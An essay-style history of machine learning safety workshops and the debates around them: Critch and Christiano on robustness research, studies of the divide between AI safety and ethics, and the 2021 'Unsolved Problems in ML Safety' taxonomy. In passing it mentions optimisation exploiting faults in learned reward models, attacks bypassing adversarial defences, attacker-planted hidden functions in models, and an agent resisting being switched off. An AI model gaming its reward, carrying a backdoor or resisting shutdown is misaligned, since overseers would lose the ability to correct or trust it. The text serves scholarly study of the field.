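This is experimental evidence for Goodfellow's view that optimisation finds the faults in a learned reward without any attacker, although a model rather than a person judged the answers. The experiment did not include the defences from the workshops, so it is not evidence that they would help. Goodfellow had foreseen this difficulty, writing on his slides that for alignment, researchers should study the "inputs that reward-maximizers will visit" rather than small changes within a norm ball. In early 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed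 thermometer encoding, one of the two defences he presented.

*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a later post, argues more narrowly that vulnerabilities are most concerning in helper systems, such as a reward model used to train a more important system, because faults in the helper can affect what the main system learns. It argues that a main system with good goals would not necessarily be dangerous just because it was easy to fool, especially if it could repair itself. The post offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, and its risk ratings are subjective. If it is right, robustness research is most useful for alignment when it deals with reward models, but the workshop experiments mostly used image classifiers.

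### Work that companies might do anyway

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described 29 research directions that could help prevent human extinction. One was calibrated confidence reports, which is close to the main subject of UDL, and another was designing systems that people can shut down or take over from. They did not rank the directions, and they expected researchers to pursue many of them for reasons unrelated to extinction.

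Critch and Krueger gave a reason to present safety research as SafeML did. Most work that might matter for existential safety also matters for smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it with present-day examples. Critch and Krueger called this "a feature, not a bug", because it could lead to collaboration. But they also went further than the SafeML panel's warning about transfer, arguing that a technique that works on current systems and fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security, which may be worse than having no technique.

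Five months later Critch rated ten research areas on his own, and he called the scores "entirely subjective". A high neglect score means too few people work on an area. The figures for 2030 were predictions.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | 3/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
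| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice (methods for group decisions) | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

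Critch gave his lowest score for helpfulness to both robustness to unfamiliar conditions, the subject of much of UDL, and preference learning, which is central to alignment. He scored interpretability high, in agreement with the SafeML panel. He expected interpretability to be almost as well covered as robustness by 2030, so the expectation that others would work on robustness cannot be the only reason he gave it a low score.

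Critch gave the low score mainly because companies need reliable systems before they can sell them. He argued that they will therefore pay for robustness research, and that it will mainly speed up product releases. He also thought that researchers in the area seldom reflect on how society works, and so may not foresee how their technology will affect it. He named Thomas Dietterich, one of the UDL organisers, as an exception. Dietterich had tried to interest the field in what makes human institutions robust, but his paper on the subject had only eight citations at the time.

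Paul Christiano, who had reviewed papers for SafeML, questioned the first reason in a reply to Critch. He thought developers weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, when deciding whether to release a system. Suppose a robot starts with 40 points for reliability and 40 for speed, and each rises by 5 points a year. The table shows the effect of robustness research that adds 10 points of reliability at the start.

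| Developer's rule | Release without the research | Release with the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability must reach 50 (Critch) | After two years, reliability 50 | Immediately, reliability 50 |
| Reliability plus speed must reach 100 (Christiano) | After two years, reliability 50 | After one year, reliability 55 |

Under Critch's rule, the public gets an equally reliable but slower robot two years earlier, while under Christiano's it gets a more reliable robot one year earlier. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that one can treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data on how companies decide.

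Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what robustness research is for. Critch imagined an operation that AI systems carry out a million times. To be even 55% sure that none of the million causes a disaster, one has to be about 99.99994% sure that each one is safe. He asked how anyone could know this after 1,000 safe trials in a controlled setting, if conditions keep changing. Even if conditions stayed the same, 1,000 trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million. Christiano pointed out that Critch had just described the basic goal of robustness research, which made the score of 1/10 hard to understand.

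Other research partly supports Critch. Training on far more varied data made CLIP more robust to many unfamiliar images, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to build such models. Resistance to deliberate attacks did not improve in the same way. Critch's rating concerns changing environments and does not mention attackers, so it has little bearing on the largest group of papers at SafeML.

Critch thought technical research helps most when it shows that developers could meet a public demand, such as fair or explainable decisions, because companies then find it harder to call the demand impossible. Daniel Filan objected in another reply that such demands can be unjust or ineffective, for instance when established companies capture a regulator and use the rules against new competitors. Filan still expected that letting more people hold AI companies accountable would reduce the risk of extinction,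 since nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. Critch's argument also applies to robustness, because a regulator can require a hospital's model to stay well calibrated on a new scanner only if someone knows how to test for that. Researchers at UDL worked on such tests.

### Social harms and the people affected

Other critics thought that technical definitions of safety left out social harms and the people who suffer them. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied the people who call their field AI safety. They described an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, that had grown out of concern about human extinction and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They examined its online forums and career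 advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their view, the community turns moral beliefs into technical solutions and policy advice that influence people far outside it.

The study appeared in an issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) quotes the editors' broader claim that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in their main publications.

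This description fits parts of the workshops, since alignment researchers spoke at SafeML and Open Philanthropy paid for prizes at two ICLR workshops. It fits UDL poorly, because its organisers wrote about medical diagnosis and digit classifiers and did not mention extinction. The simplest alternative explanation for UDL's technical focus is that its organisers specialised in statistics and deep learning and invited work they knew how to judge.

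Some organisers did include social harms. SafeML's call included fairness, and the panel's request for more input from social scientists suggests that participants knew a mathematical definition of fairness was not enough. In 2021 the organisers of ICLR's *Responsible AI (RAI)* workshop covered safety and robustness alongside fairness and interpretability. They invited speakers with a background in social work and planned to discuss poverty and homelessness as well as self-driving cars. They also wanted to examine where existing definitions of safety and fairness fall short and how these aims conflict. The conferences thus allowed a wider framing, and the narrower framing of the other workshops was their organisers' choice.

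In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A study of a hiring program that discriminates would then count as much as a study of an agent that resists being switched off. They find the definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk.

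Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for the same division in co-authorship records. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They counted a paper as mixed if it contained keywords from both fields, and only 609 (9.5%) did. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

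That figure needs some care because 51% of those authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller's percentages for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) produce a total of exactly 83.1% if every author belongs to one field or the other, so the calculation seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. There is still a real division between the purely safety and purely ethics authors, since only about half of their links would be within one field if they chose collaborators at random and collaborated equally often.

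Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from how scientists generally collaborate. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

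None of this shows that the workshops caused or reduced the division. The data start in 2020, after SafeML, and leave out most workshop papers. Researchers can also learn from each other's work without coauthoring papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, instead compared the subjects of 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers. Most of the safety papers came from laboratories and individual researchers. Ethics researchers had concentrated on injustice and harms that people already experience, and safety researchers on risks they expected from more capable systems. Both groups were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Some of the contrast results from drawing the two collections from different sources, so the overlap is more informative. The overlap also fits the SafeML panel's choice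 of interpretability as common ground.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the two groups deal with each other. The groups can attack each other, ignore each other, share a venue while talking past each other, or look for common problems and state their disagreements openly. SafeML had elements of the last two. Its call listed both fairness and reward hacking under specification without connecting them, but the organisers held a panel on what the areas had in common.

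Some researchers who worried about extinction agreed with the social critics about priorities, though for different reasons. Critch rated fairness and accountability far above robustness, and ARCHES includes the argument that problems of fairness, accountability and transparency could become matters of survival as AI systems gain influence over society.

### The 2021 redefinition and the 2022 workshop

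In September 2021, Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", which divided the field into four parts. The table compares the paper with UDL, which Hendrycks had helped organise two months earlier.

| Part | What UDL already covered | What the paper added |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (withstanding hazards) | Distribution shift, adversarial examples | More attention to rare, extreme events |
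| Monitoring (identifying hazards) | Unfamiliar inputs, calibration | Honest answers, hidden functions that an attacker has planted in a model |
| Alignment (steering systems) | Nothing | Learning human values, objectives that are hard to game |
| External safety (how people handle the systems) | Nothing | Machine learning for defence against hackers and for better decisions by institutions |

The first three parts are close to SafeML's robustness, assurance and specification. External safety was new, although the SafeML panel had already asked for better cybersecurity. The new definition was wider than UDL's but narrower than SafeML's in that fairness and privacy, which had been topics at SafeML, were not among the paper's main problems.

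In a later series of posts, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had written the paper for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He then presented many of the same research areas as ways to reduce that risk. By his own account, therefore, one UDL organiser chose technical language partly to suit his audience. The posts do not show that this language persuaded anyone, or that the other UDL organisers had the same motive.

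The NeurIPS ML Safety workshop of December 2022 used the same four parts but renamed external safety "systemic safety". Its organisers included Carlini, Hendrycks from UDL, Krakovna from SafeML, Dawn Song from the 2021 ICLR workshop on security and safety, and Steinhardt from the 2017 alignment workshop. They discussed extinction much more openly than the earlier organisers had. They offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how the work related to existential risk.

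The second prize makes it hard to judge whether academics had become more receptive, because authors now had a financial reason to discuss the subject. The prize was far larger than the $1,000 award at the 2021 ICLR workshop, and it closely matches what Ahmed and colleagues wrote about prize competitions. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later collected papers to represent AI safety, they listed the ML Safety workshop for 2022 to 2024 among their sources, alongside laboratories such as Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.
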